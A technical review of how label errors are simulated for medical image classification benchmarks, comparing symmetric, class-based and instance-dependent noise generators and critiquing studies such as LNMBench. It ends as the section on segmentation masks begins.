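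| Reference grade | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2% | <1% | 0% | <1% |
| Mild | 37% | 52% | 11% | <1% | 0% |
| Moderate | 10% | 7% | 76% | 7% | 1% |
| Severe | 0% | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Proliferative | 0% | 0% | 4% | 9% | 87% |

This rescaling also makes "mild" the most common label for mild disease, which it was not in the original matrix, so the simulation loses the feature most likely to mislead a model. Scaling up can be impossible. Reaching 20% noise on the original mix of patients would mean nearly doubling every error probability, which would make the chance of mislabelling a mild case 131%.

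A measured matrix is also limited by its sample. None of the 50 severe cases received the grade "none", but a true rate of up to about 6% could produce that result. One group's errors also may not resemble another's. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation*, had ophthalmologists relabel retinal photographs from a public collection in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. In a selection of nearly 20,000, 8,001 were originally labelled healthy, compared with 11,739 by the ophthalmologists' majority vote. The original labels seem to have mostly overstated disease, the opposite of the tendency that Krause and colleagues found.

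### What a stated noise rate means

Two experimenters can both report 20% symmetric noise and corrupt different numbers of labels. In the symmetric matrix above, the replacement is always a wrong label. Under another convention, the experimenter selects 20% of the cases and gives each a label drawn from all the classes, including the true one. Some of the selected cases then keep their correct label. If r is the nominal rate and K is the number of classes, the actual noise rate is:

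r × (K − 1)/K

If corrupted labels are redrawn uniformly from all classes, including the true one, a nominal noise rate of 20% changes 17.8% of labels with nine classes, 16% with five and only 10% with two. Results are therefore not comparable, without a correction, with those from noise that always changes the label, especially on tasks with few classes. *DivideMix* (2020), which introduced a widely used noisy-label method, gives separate results for symmetric noise in which a corrupted label cannot keep its true value.

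Some publications describe one version of symmetric noise but give the formula for another. In LNMBench, Ma and colleagues describe it as a random choice from all classes, including the true one. Their formula, however, gives each label a probability of r/(K − 1), which is correct for each wrong label when the true one is excluded. Read literally, the formula also applies to the true label, and with nine classes and 20% noise the probabilities then add up to 22.5% instead of 100%. They use the same formula for asymmetric noise, although they describe that as a flip to one specific, similar class. *LongReMix* (2021) has the same mismatch for symmetric noise, so the confusion predates LNMBench by at least four years. A reader who wants to reproduce such a benchmark has to check the code or, better, count the changed labels.

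"Asymmetric" is even less precise. In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026), it means that each class has its own error rate, drawn at random around a target. The overall noise level is calculated from the diagonal of the matrix, so it matches the share of wrong labels only if the classes are equally large. By that measure, the ophthalmologists' matrix has a noise level of 29% on the photographs where 11% of the labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues also call their simulated noise on skin images asymmetric, but they based it on a model's training loss, which varies from case to case.

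### Why symmetric noise is forgiving

Suppose eyes with a certain appearance are healthy (grade "none") 50% of the time, mildly diseased 40% of the time and moderately diseased 10% of the time. A model that must choose one grade should choose "none". Symmetric noise changes many labels but does not change that choice.

To see why, let p be the probability of a given grade before corruption. A case with that grade keeps its label with probability 1 − r. A case with any other grade receives this label with probability r/(K − 1). The probability of observing the label after corruption, q, is the sum of the two contributions:

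q = (1 − r) × p + r/(K − 1) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives a straight line:

q = r/(K − 1) + [1 − rK/(K − 1)] × p

For five grades at 20% noise, q = 0.05 + 0.75p. Every grade follows the same line, and while the line slopes upwards, the grade with the highest p also has the highest q. The slope is positive as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, which is 80% for five grades. The next-class matrix has no such common line:

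| Labels for eyes of this appearance | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before corruption | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| After 20% symmetric noise | 42.5% | 35% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| After 20% next-class noise | 40% | 42% | 16% | 2% | 0% |

Under symmetric noise, "none" remains the most common label. Under next-class noise, "mild" becomes the most common, because more healthy eyes are relabeled "mild" than mild eyes are relabeled "moderate". A model that learned the next-class labels perfectly would therefore predict the wrong grade.

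Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derive the (K − 1)/K limit in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* and extend it to noise in which each class can flip to only s others, where the limit is s/(s + 1). If each class flips to only one other, the limit is 50% regardless of the number of classes, because above that rate the wrong label outnumbers the right one. They trained a small neural network on artificial points from up to ten classes, and its accuracy on clean labels held up until the noise neared the predicted limits, then fell steeply.

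These limits for asymmetric noise apply to clear cases, and the table shows that 20% can be enough to change the answer for an uncertain one. The mathematical guarantees reflect this. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved that with certain loss functions, such as mean absolute error, the classifier that is best on clean labels is also best on symmetrically corrupted ones if the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K. Their proof for asymmetric noise needs two further conditions. In every row of the matrix, the correct label must be more probable than any single wrong one, and a classifier must be able to separate the clean classes without error. Few medical tasks meet the second condition, and the ophthalmologists' original matrix fails the first. However, Ghosh and colleagues found in experiments that these loss functions worked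 well under asymmetric noise even when the second condition might not hold.

Symmetric noise can still do harm. The derivation assumes enough data to estimate the probabilities, and noise makes the differences between them smaller. At 20% noise with five grades, the gap between "none" and "mild" in the example shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5, so detecting it takes roughly 1.8 times as many cases. At 50% noise, detecting it takes about seven times as many. A large neural network can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the probabilities, so its accuracy may fall well before the noise reaches the limit.

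### What a collapse at 90% means

Some benchmarks go up to 90% noise. For nine classes, the limit is 8/9, or 88.9%, so the choice of convention decides which side of it the test falls on:

| Replacement label | True label | Each wrong label | Actual noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 10% | 11.25% | 90% |
| Any of the nine, including the true one | 20% | 10% | 80% |

If the replacement is always wrong, the true label is rarer than any single wrong one. A model that learned the label probabilities perfectly and chose the most common label would be wrong on every clear case. In principle, a method given the matrix could choose the rarest label instead, but most noisy-label methods rely on the correct label being the most common. They are therefore expected to fail in such a test, and their failure doesn't show which of them is more robust.

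If the replacement can be the true label, the true label is twice as common as any wrong one. The labels therefore still indicate the right answer, and a collapse means the method failed to find it, perhaps because it had too little data or memorised the errors.

LNMBench includes a test of this kind on PathMNIST, a set of small colorectal tissue images in nine classes. By the end of training at 90% symmetric noise, every method scored below the 11% expected from guessing. This result fits the paper's formula better than its wording, but it doesn't prove which convention the code used. Either way, a ranking at 90% noise has little bearing on clinical data, where labels that are wrong nine times out of ten would be useless for other reasons. At 50%, the noise is far below the limit for nine classes under both conventions.

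### Imbalanced classes

Most medical datasets contain many more healthy cases than diseased ones, so symmetric noise makes the "disease" labels much less reliable than the "healthy" ones. In a dataset of 900 healthy and 100 diseased patients, flipping 20% of the labels in each group gives 180 healthy patients a false "disease" label and leaves 80 diseased patients with a correct one. Of the 260 patients now labelled "disease", 69% are healthy. Only 20 of the 740 "healthy" labels are wrong.

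Human errors can follow a quite different pattern. When Krause and colleagues' photographs are divided into healthy eyes and eyes with any retinopathy, the ophthalmologists' majority grade was wrong for 3% of healthy eyes and 26% of diseased ones. Applied to the same 1,000 patients, those rates give about 26 false "disease" labels and 74 true ones, so 26% of the "disease" labels are wrong. The ophthalmologists were much more likely to miss disease than to report it falsely, whereas symmetric flips affect both classes at the same rate and mix the true cases with many more false ones.

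When a dataset has many classes and a strong imbalance, label noise can make the rarest labels almost meaningless. Li and Wang used ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images in eight classes. The largest class has 12,875 images, and the smallest, a benign growth called dermatofibroma, has 239. Applying 40% symmetric noise to the whole collection would leave about 143 images with a true "dermatofibroma" label and give about 1,434 others a false one, so 91% of the dermatofibroma labels would be wrong.

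This may explain why symmetric noise was more harmful in Li and Wang's experiment. They trained small classifiers on features from a large image model, which they left unchanged, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. With ordinary cross-entropy training, which has no protection against label noise, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% on clean labels to 53.6% at 40% asymmetric noise and 45.4% at 40% symmetric noise. They also gave rare classes more weight in training, a common remedy for imbalance. Symmetric noise adds the same amount to the probability of every label, and the weighting increases that amount most for the rare classes, so the most probable class is no longer guaranteed to rank first.

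The ranking of methods also depended on the type of noise. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects the training cases it fits most easily and passes them to the other, on the assumption that their labels are correct. At 40% symmetric noise, it beat the cross-entropy baseline by 5 percentage points. At 40% asymmetric noise, it fell 18 points below the baseline and recognised no cases from three rare classes, although its overall accuracy was still 68%. This collapse did not occur on blood-cell images, where the classes were less imbalanced. Under symmetric noise, ELR, which holds a model close to its early predictions, scored 55.6%, against 51.9% for a filtering method that Li and Wang had adapted. Under asymmetric noise, the filtering method scored 56.7% and ELR 53.3%. Researchers often favour their own method unintentionally, for example by tuning it more carefully, but that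 would not explain this reversal. Testing only with symmetric noise would have favoured Co-teaching over the baseline without revealing that it could miss three diseases entirely on the same kind of dataset.

### Noise in some classes and accuracy in another

Asymmetric noise can leave some classes clean, so it can be used to test whether label errors in one class harm accuracy in another. Earlier work on everyday photographs found little such harm. In *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023) suspected that there would be more harm with medical images, because their classes often look alike.

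They compared PathMNIST, whose tissue classes look similar to a layperson, with OrganAMNIST, a set of CT images of 11 organs that are easy to tell apart. In each run they kept one class clean and flipped labels among the others, with a probability ranging from 0 to 100%. They tried three clean classes per dataset and trained a standard neural network at least three times for each setting. They used a small set of correctly labelled images to choose the best version of each model.

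Accuracy on the corrupted classes fell gradually up to 80% noise and sharply after that. Khanal and colleagues attribute the gradual initial decline to the clean validation images, but the theory predicts much the same pattern. They flipped labels symmetrically among the corrupted classes, ten in the organ data and eight in the tissue data, so the theoretical limits are 90% and 87.5% noise.

Accuracy on the clean organ stayed fairly steady, and for the left lung it did not drop even when every other label was wrong. Accuracy on the clean tissue class varied widely without a consistent pattern, and for smooth muscle it rose as the other labels got worse. Khanal and colleagues conclude that noise spreads between similar-looking classes. The evidence for this is weak because the tissue results varied a lot at every noise level, including zero, so something other than label noise must account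 for part of the variation. One possible cause is that the tissue test set comes from a separate collection. The images were also only 28 pixels wide, too small to show much of the texture that distinguishes one tissue from another.

The design also leaves out the kind of confusion that matters most in a clinic. No label was changed from the clean class to a corrupted class, or the reverse. When mild retinopathy is recorded as "none", diseased images enter the healthy class, and an experiment that keeps one class free of such errors cannot measure the harm they cause.

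A follow-up, *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels* (Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024), mainly tested whether a model copes better with noise if it first learns from the images without labels. It used larger images and five datasets, including the tissue images from which PathMNIST was made. Under symmetric noise, accuracy fell before the theoretical limit, which the researchers attributed to wrong labels spoiling the features the network learns. The best kinds of pretraining helped considerably under symmetric noise but much less under asymmetric noise, except on DermNet, a set of photographs of 23 skin conditions.

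The limits may explain this. For the asymmetric noise, the researchers sorted the classes into groups and flipped labels only within a group. DermNet's groups had 4, 7 and 12 conditions, so each condition had at least three possible wrong labels and the limits were between 75% and 92%. In a chest X-ray dataset with three classes, only the labels for COVID-19 and other infections could be swapped, which gives a limit of 50%. The researchers tested noise rates from 30% to 70%. At 50%, the labels no longer distinguish the two kinds of infection, and at 60% and 70% most of the labels for each are wrong, which pretraining cannot make up for. The nominal rate also overstates the noise in the dataset as a whole, because the normal X-rays kept their labels. At a nominal 50%, only 34% of the training labels were wrong.

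The choice of groups is doubtful too. ChatGPT sorted the classes for two of the datasets, and in the tissue data it put lymphocytes, mucus, debris and empty background together. A pathologist is unlikely to mistake a cluster of lymphocytes for empty background. Such noise is asymmetric, but the choice of which labels to swap isn't based on mistakes that annotators actually made.

### What flipping by class leaves out

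Even a carefully measured matrix gives every case in a class the same chance of a wrong label, whether it is a retina with a faint microaneurysm that most annotators miss or one full of haemorrhages. Simulated errors therefore fall mostly on clear cases, where a model can easily spot them, and Oyen and colleagues argue that tests with such noise are bound to be optimistic. Noise that depends on the case addresses this problem.

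A single matrix also treats all annotators as if they made the same kinds of errors. The two Iraqi pathologists who graded the same prostate slides used the scale so differently that an average of the two describes neither. An experimenter can give each simulated annotator a separate matrix, but their errors on a given case are still independent unless the procedure links them. Real annotators' errors can be linked, because one speck of dust on a lens can mislead all of them. If three simulated annotators each follow the symmetric matrix above, at least two of them agree on the same wrong grade for only about 3% of eyes.

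Finally, every flip replaces a label assumed correct with another from the same list. Flipping therefore cannot represent cases that experts are unable to settle or that fit no label on the list. When Ju and colleagues had their photographs relabelled, the majority vote put 3,036 of them, about 15% of the selection, in a category for other eye diseases that the original grades did not include.

| Property of real errors | Symmetric | Next-class or paired-class | Measured matrix |
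|---|---|---|---|
| Overall noise rate | Yes, if the convention is clear | Yes, if the convention is clear | Yes, for the same mix of classes |
| Different error rates for different classes | No | Only if the designer sets them | Yes |
| Direction of confusion | No | As the designer assumes | Yes, for the annotators measured |
| More errors on difficult cases | No | No | No |
| Habits of individual annotators | No | No | Only with a matrix for each annotator |
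| Shared mistakes on the same case | Only by chance | Only by chance | Only by chance |
| Ambiguous cases | No | No | No |

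## Making simulated errors depend on the case and the annotator

Suppose a two-class dataset has 1,000 cases, of which 150 are borderline, and 100 labels are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 15 of them land on borderline cases, so about 10% of the borderline labels are wrong. If 90 of the errors fall on borderline cases, the overall noise rate is still 10%, but 60% of the borderline labels are wrong, compared with about 1% of the others.

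Random errors leave the correct label as the most common one for every kind of case, but concentrated errors make the wrong label the most common one among borderline cases. If this happens in both classes, a model that learns the labels perfectly calls diseased borderline cases healthy and healthy ones diseased. It gets the 850 clear cases right and the 150 borderline cases wrong, for an accuracy of 85%. Errors that mostly run in one direction shift the model's boundary instead.

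An error rate of 60% is plausible, since the ophthalmologists' majority grade in Krause and colleagues' study was wrong for 70% of eyes with mild disease. Some theoretical work rules such cases out. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes that for any given appearance, the error rates of the two classes add up to less than 100%, whereas in the example they add up to 120%. Oyen and colleagues studied noise concentrated near the boundary between classes and found that even a small amount could sharply reduce accuracy. To imitate this kind of error, a generator has to make difficult cases more likely to get a wrong label, which two generators described as instance-dependent don't do.

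### Random projections

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, used a generator that has since become common. It has five steps:

1. Draw a flip rate for each case from a bell curve centred on the target noise rate, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, cut off at 0 and 100%.
2. Fill a table with random numbers for each true class.
3. Multiply the image's features by the table for its true class. This is the random projection, and it gives a score for every possible label.
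4. Rule out the true class and turn the other scores into probabilities that add up to the flip rate.
5. Draw the observed label. The true class keeps whatever probability is left.

Xia and colleagues varied the flip rate between cases because they considered that more realistic. However, step 1 sets each rate without using the image, so a blurred photograph is no more likely than a sharp one to get a high rate. The image affects only which wrong label a flipped case receives. In a two-class task there is only one wrong label, so the result is ordinary symmetric noise.

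With more classes, similar images tend to receive the same wrong label, which gives a model a pattern to learn. This pattern comes from random numbers and has no medical meaning, so a retina with mild disease could be mislabelled "proliferative" as easily as "none".

The cut-off also changes the average noise rate. A bell curve centred on 10% loses its lower tail at 0, which raises the average to about 13%. A curve centred on 90% loses its upper tail, which lowers the average to about 87%.

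### Masking the true class in LNMBench

Ma and colleagues objected that random projections may not resemble experts' errors. For LNMBench, their benchmark of noisy-label methods for medical images, they replaced the random tables with a neural network trained on clean labels. The network gives each training image a probability for every class. The algorithm sets the true class's probability to zero and rescales the others to add up to 100%. It then draws a flip rate from the same bell curve as before and divides it among the wrong classes in those proportions.

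The table shows these steps for two eyes with mild retinopathy, using invented figures. The flip rate drawn for each eye happens to be 20%.

| Probability of each label | None | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output for a clear case | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Network's output for a borderline case | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Either case after masking and renormalising | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Either case at a flip rate of 20% | 15% | 80% | 5% |

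The network gives the correct class a much lower probability for the borderline eye than for the clear one, but masking removes that probability, so both eyes end up with the same probabilities for the wrong classes. The algorithm therefore improves the choice of wrong label, which now reflects the similarities between diseases that the network has learned, but it still spreads the errors evenly over easy and hard cases. Ma and colleagues describe it as using the model's uncertainty, and their code may do so in a way that the published steps omit. A simple remedy would be to set each case's flip rate in proportion to the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes, which is 60% for the borderline eye and 4% for the clear one.

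*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that a new type of classifier outperformed the others tested on six medical datasets at symmetric noise rates of 30% and above, but makes no claim of superiority under LNMBench's noise. It explains this by saying that the flips concentrate on ambiguous images, but under the published algorithm they do not. A likelier explanation is that the wrong labels follow real resemblances between classes and are therefore easier to learn.

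### Generators that target difficult cases

*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to simulate annotators. The researchers split the training data in half, trained a pool of "rater models" on the clean labels of one half, and had each model label the other half. For each case in that second half, they picked one of the models' labels at random, as if the case had gone to whichever doctor was free. A case that most of the models misclassify is likely to get a wrong label, and several models can make the same mistake on it.

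The rater models had different architectures, so they tended to make different errors. To get more noise, Gu and colleagues mostly trained them for less time. For one set of everyday photographs, models in the low-noise pool trained for 80,000 steps and those in the high-noise pool for only 5,000. Gu and colleagues admit that reaching a chosen noise rate this way takes much more trial and error than flipping labels at random. The method also uses up about half the training data, which is a serious drawback for a small medical collection.

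Because the experimenter knows which rater gave each label, this kind of noise can also test methods that use information about annotators. Gu and colleagues built one that predicts the correct label from the image, the observed label and facts about the rater, such as its accuracy and length of training. On PatchCamelyon, a dataset for detecting cancer in lymph node images, it reached 77.6% accuracy at 23% noise, compared with 72.9% for the baseline. Both methods were given the correct labels for a tenth of the training cases.

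Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, needed only one network and kept the whole dataset. They averaged the network's predictions over training and found the wrong class with the highest average probability for each case. They then ranked the cases by that probability and changed the labels of the top 10%, 20% or another chosen share to that class. This method matches the chosen noise rate exactly, but it concentrates the errors too heavily in hard cases. At 20% noise, the hardest fifth of the cases all have wrong labels and the rest all have correct ones, whereas doctors get many hard cases right. Even a perfect filter for wrong labels would then leave the model with no examples of the hardest cases to learn from.

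Gao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Typicality- and instance-dependent label noise-combating*, designed a generator for polyps, growths in the bowel that doctors classify during a colonoscopy. They regard a polyp as typical if it lies far from the boundaries that a simple classifier draws between the classes. The nearer it lies to a boundary, the more likely its label is to flip. Their printed formula for the probability of a flip does the opposite:

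1 − e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance from the boundary and λ sets the overall noise rate. With λ at 1, the probability of a flipped label is about 10% at a distance of 0.1 and about 86% at a distance of 2, so typical polyps would get most of the wrong labels. Dropping the "1 −" gives the behaviour Gao and colleagues describe. Their plots show flipped labels near the boundaries, so the mistake is probably in the formula, not the code, but anyone who implements the generator from the article will get the wrong kind of noise.

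A newer approach makes the images harder to label instead of making the annotators worse. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images with blur, fog, compression and similar defects at three strengths, then had several networks label them. The experimenter then knows what caused most of the errors. This could suit medical photographs, since image artefacts also led to some of the disagreements over retinopathy grades. Islam and colleagues have tried it only on everyday photographs, handwritten digits and census records.

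| Generator | Which cases get wrong labels | Which wrong label they get | Several annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Random | Set by a random projection of the image | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Random | Usually a class the network finds plausible | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Those the rater models get wrong | The rater model's answer | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Those the network finds hardest | The network's likeliest wrong class | No |
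| Gao and colleagues | Mostly those near a class boundary | Drawn according to distance from the other classes' boundaries | No |
| Islam and colleagues | Those that networks misread after degradation | The network's answer | Yes |

### Distance from human labels

Gu and colleagues compared the labels from their simulated annotators with human labels for 10,000 everyday photographs in ten classes, about 50 per photograph. They measured the mean total variation distance, which compares how two groups of annotators divide their labels on each image. Suppose people call an image "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, while the simulated annotators say "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "frog" 10%. The shares differ by 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. The distance for that image is half the total, or 0.2, and the measure is the average over all images. It is 0 if the two groups divide their labels identically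 on every image and 1 if they never choose the same label for an image.

The people were wrong only 4.8% of the time, much less often than the rater models, so Gu and colleagues multiplied the human errors until the noise rates matched, at 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4%. For comparison, they also made labels with uniform flips (symmetric noise) and with class-based flips, which followed the rater models' transition matrix. The last row of the table gives the distance for labels with no errors, which equals the noise rate of the human labels. This row is not from their study.

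| Simulated labels | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Class-based flips | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Rater models | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |
| No errors (calculated) | 0.130 | 0.217 | 0.524 |

Of the three kinds of simulated noise, noise from the rater models came closest to the human labels, but not by much. Its distance from the human labels was smaller than that of uniform flips by 13% at low noise, 10% at medium noise and 6% at high noise. Compared with class-based flips, the reductions were 8%, 6% and 3%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap at high noise.

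Comparison with error-free labels shows how far the rater models still are from reproducing human errors. A simulated error on an image that people labelled correctly adds to the distance, so a simulation whose errors mostly fall on such images scores worse than error-free labels. At low noise, the distance would be 0.26 if the human and simulated errors never fell on the same image. It was about a third lower than that for the rater models and about a fifth lower for uniform flips. Even a perfect simulation would not have reached zero, because Gu and colleagues drew only ten simulated labels per image.

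Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the gain. The class-based flips used the rater models' transition matrix, so the difference between those two rows isolates the benefit of putting errors on the right images. But a matrix measured from the human labels might have done better, and Gu and colleagues did not try one. The human labels are also partly artificial, because at high noise they contain 11 times as many errors as people made. Annotators who really were wrong half the time would probably also have mislabeled images that these people found easy.

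Islam and colleagues report that labels from their degraded images are closer to human labels than labels from rater models are, with a distance of 0.133 against 0.180 at about 10% noise. The comparison isn't valid because the two distances were measured against different sets of human labels. The rater-model figures are identical to those of Gu and colleagues, who used human labels with multiplied errors. Islam and colleagues must have measured their own labels against something close to the original human labels, because one set with 2.8% noise had a distance of 0.051. Its distance from the labels with multiplied errors, 13% of which were wrong, could not have been below 0.10.

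Gao and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on medical data, using 152 colonoscopy videos of three types of polyp. The polyp types had been confirmed under the microscope, and the data included diagnoses from experts and beginners. Their table gives noise rates of 35.5% for the experts and 50% for the beginners, though the text reverses the two in places.

| Simulated labels | Distance from experts | Distance from beginners |
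|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 0.464 | 0.434 |
| Flips to a neighbouring class | 0.420 | 0.449 |
| Random projections | 0.380 | 0.391 |
| Typicality | 0.344 | 0.358 |

Typicality comes closest in both columns, but the margins of error for random projections are 0.15 and 0.22, so it is hard to tell the two instance-dependent generators apart. Labels without errors would have scored 0.5 against the beginners and about 0.355 against the experts. Typicality does much better than that against the beginners but only barely better against the experts.

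Gao and colleagues also tested whether methods that worked well on the simulated noise worked well on the real diagnoses. On a separate collection of 8,000 colonoscopy images with 40% simulated noise, the baseline reached 68%, an earlier method for instance-dependent noise 75% and their own method 86%. After training on the experts' diagnoses of the videos, the three methods correctly classified 6, 10 and 12 of the 15 test videos, respectively. The matching order is encouraging, but the two-video difference between the earlier method and theirs could easily be due to chance, and they designed their method with this kind of noise in mind.

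### Harder with two classes, easier with many

Gu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on rater-model noise and on random flips at the same noise rate. These are some of the accuracies on clean test labels:

| Task | Classes | Noise rate | Rater-model noise | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 2 | 10% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| PatchCamelyon | 2 | 18% | 78.9% | 82.2% |
| PatchCamelyon | 2 | 23% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
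| Cats or dogs | 2 | 20% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| Everyday photographs | 10 | 19% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Everyday photographs | 10 | 48% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Everyday photographs | 100 | 25% | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Everyday photographs | 100 | 43% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Rater-model noise was harder than random flips with two classes and much easier with 100. Most of the noisy-label methods they tried showed the same pattern. Their explanation for the two-class tasks matches the borderline example, since the rater models' errors cluster around the boundary that the network has to learn. With 100 classes, a rater model usually confuses similar things, such as two kinds of mammal, so its errors affect only the boundaries between similar classes. Random flips can label a mammal as a vehicle, so they affect every boundary. The rater models' labels also pass on some of what those networks learned from clean data,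 because a wrong label that names a similar animal gives the new model more information than one chosen at random.

Many medical tasks have two classes, and a disease grade has at most two adjacent grades. For these tasks, the PatchCamelyon result suggests that random flips make label noise look less harmful than it is. At 23% noise, the difference was six percentage points.

### Networks' mistakes and doctors' mistakes

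Except for random projections, all these generators use a trained classifier to decide which errors are plausible, but a network's mistakes differ from a doctor's. A network doesn't make errors from fatigue, as doctors do. The colour of a tissue stain may mislead it, even when a pathologist would ignore the colour. A network given a shrunken photograph may also miss a microaneurysm that the annotator could see at full size.

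Networks and doctors have trouble with some of the same cases. The skin images that Cino and colleagues' networks got wrong also divided the dermatologists. A network can therefore help to identify difficult cases, but it won't necessarily choose the same wrong diagnosis as a doctor, or choose it as often.

The choice of generator may also favour some methods over others. Co-teaching and DivideMix treat the labels that a network fits most easily as correct. This suits random flips, because the wrong labels are harder to fit. When a similar network has generated the wrong labels, the method's own networks fit them more easily, so the method may keep them and discard correct labels on difficult cases. On the ten-class photographs at 19% noise, Co-teaching beat the baseline by 13.3 percentage points under random flips but by only 3.2 under rater-model noise. Chen and colleagues likewise found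 that networks fitted instance-dependent noise more easily than uniform noise and reached a lower peak accuracy when trained on it.

Islam and colleagues found that whether Co-teaching beat ordinary training depended on which of two instance-dependent generators produced the noise, even at almost the same noise rate. With 48% noise from a rater model, Co-teaching scored 65.8% and ordinary training 63.3%. With 49% noise from networks that labelled images degraded with random speckle, Co-teaching scored 44.9% and ordinary training 60.6%. The networks labelled so many of the degraded images "frog" that only 24% of the images with that label were frogs, and a label that appears so consistently is easy to fit. DivideMix also did badly, but in this study it was already 15 points below ordinary training at 11% noise, so its settings may have been poor. At low and medium noise, the two generators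 gave similar results for all the methods.

Some of this penalty may be fair. Doctors also make most of their errors on confusing cases, and a method that handles plausible wrong labels badly may fail in a hospital too. The penalty is unfair to the extent that the noise generator and the tested method share quirks that doctors lack. An experimenter could check for this by generating the noise with one type of network and testing methods built on another. If the ranking of methods changed with the generator's architecture, it would be a poor predictor of how well they handle real annotators' errors.

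### A noise generator trained on the test set

LNMBench describes training its noise-generating network on "a clean reference set". In the published algorithm, this is the test set, the same images on which Ma and colleagues score the methods. One possible advantage is that the network has not memorised the training images it relabels. However, the wrong labels now carry some information about the test images into training. The amount is probably small at low noise, when most labels still come from the original dataset, but at a nominal 90% the network supplies almost nine in ten training labels. The leak affects every method, though not necessarily equally, because methods that fit the wrong labels closely would learn more from it.

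The small size of the test sets may be a bigger problem. DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images in seven classes, has 7,008 training images but only 2,005 test images, and a network trained on those 2,005 will learn little about the rare diseases. For that reason alone, its wrong labels may be skewed towards the common diseases. With PathMNIST, whose test set comes from a separate collection, the network's confusions may also partly reflect differences between laboratories.

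These problems are not hard to avoid. An experimenter can divide the training set into five parts, train a network on four of them, use it to generate noisy labels for the fifth, and repeat until every part has them. No network then relabels images it was trained on, and the test set stays untouched.

### The designers' replies

Chen and colleagues use networks' mistakes because they want noise that is hard for networks, and the classes that a network already confuses are an obvious source of it. This is a good argument for a stress test, and it doesn't depend on the noise being realistic. But it gives no reason to expect that the method that does best in the test will also do best on doctors' labels.

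Gu and colleagues claim only that their noise is closer to human labels than random flips are, and their figures support this for everyday photographs. Because they pool different architectures, the noise also depends less on the quirks of any one network. Islam and colleagues degrade the images so that they don't need bad annotators, but they acknowledge that the choice of networks still affects which wrong labels are most common. They also caution that the human labels they used don't show how people would label badly degraded images.

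Ma and colleagues accept that simulated errors are less complex than real annotation errors, particularly in medicine, where cases are often ambiguous and experts disagree. They consider tests on real annotation noise more meaningful, so LNMBench also includes three datasets whose wrong labels came from health workers, doctors or report-reading software.

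## Simulating errors in outlines, boxes and landmarks

Annotators draw many medical labels on the image instead of choosing them from a list. They may outline a tumour, put a box around a shadow on a chest X-ray, or mark an anatomical landmark in the brain. Software stores an outline as a mask, which records whether each pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan) is inside the structure. Producing such masks is called segmentation.

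### Flipping pixels one at a time

An experimenter could use a transition matrix to flip each pixel's label independently. Suppose a lesion covers 1,300 of the 65,500 pixels in an image, and each pixel has a 5% chance of flipping. The lesion loses about 65 pixels, while about 3,200 false ones appear across the background. The Dice score between the corrupted mask and the original is only 0.43, yet the lesion is still visible in the mask. Giving each pixel the majority label of the 3 × 3 block around it would repair nearly all the damage, because in a uniform area the chance that at least five of the nine pixels have flipped is about 1 in 30,000. A network also uses neighbouring pixels, so it can learn to ignore this noise in much the same way.

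Human annotators draw outlines, so where a line strays, a whole strip of pixels gets the wrong label. Most of these strips lie along the edge of the structure, especially where it fades into the surrounding tissue. Annotators also overlook whole structures or outline something that isn't there. Flipping pixel labels independently resembles a few stray clicks at best. The simulated annotators in Renjie He's comparison of STAPLE with majority voting scattered their errors in this way.

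A matrix that varies across the image can put more errors near the edges, but it can't represent an overlooked lesion if each pixel flips independently. If an annotator misses a 100-pixel lesion half the time, every pixel in it has a 50% chance of a wrong label. Flipping the pixels independently produces a speckled lesion with about half its pixels labeled, and practically never the whole lesion or none of it.

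Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images*, measured how much it helps to let the matrix vary. Their method learns the correct outline and each annotator's error probabilities together, assuming that pixels are independent once the image is known. They tested it on LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans in which four radiologists outlined abnormalities. The Dice score was 74.1 with a separate matrix for every pixel of every image and 70.9 with one fixed matrix for each radiologist. The gap was wider, 68.1 against 63.3, when the method had only one radiologist's outline per image. A radiologist's errors therefore seem to depend on the image, as they do in classification.

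### Growing and shrinking the mask

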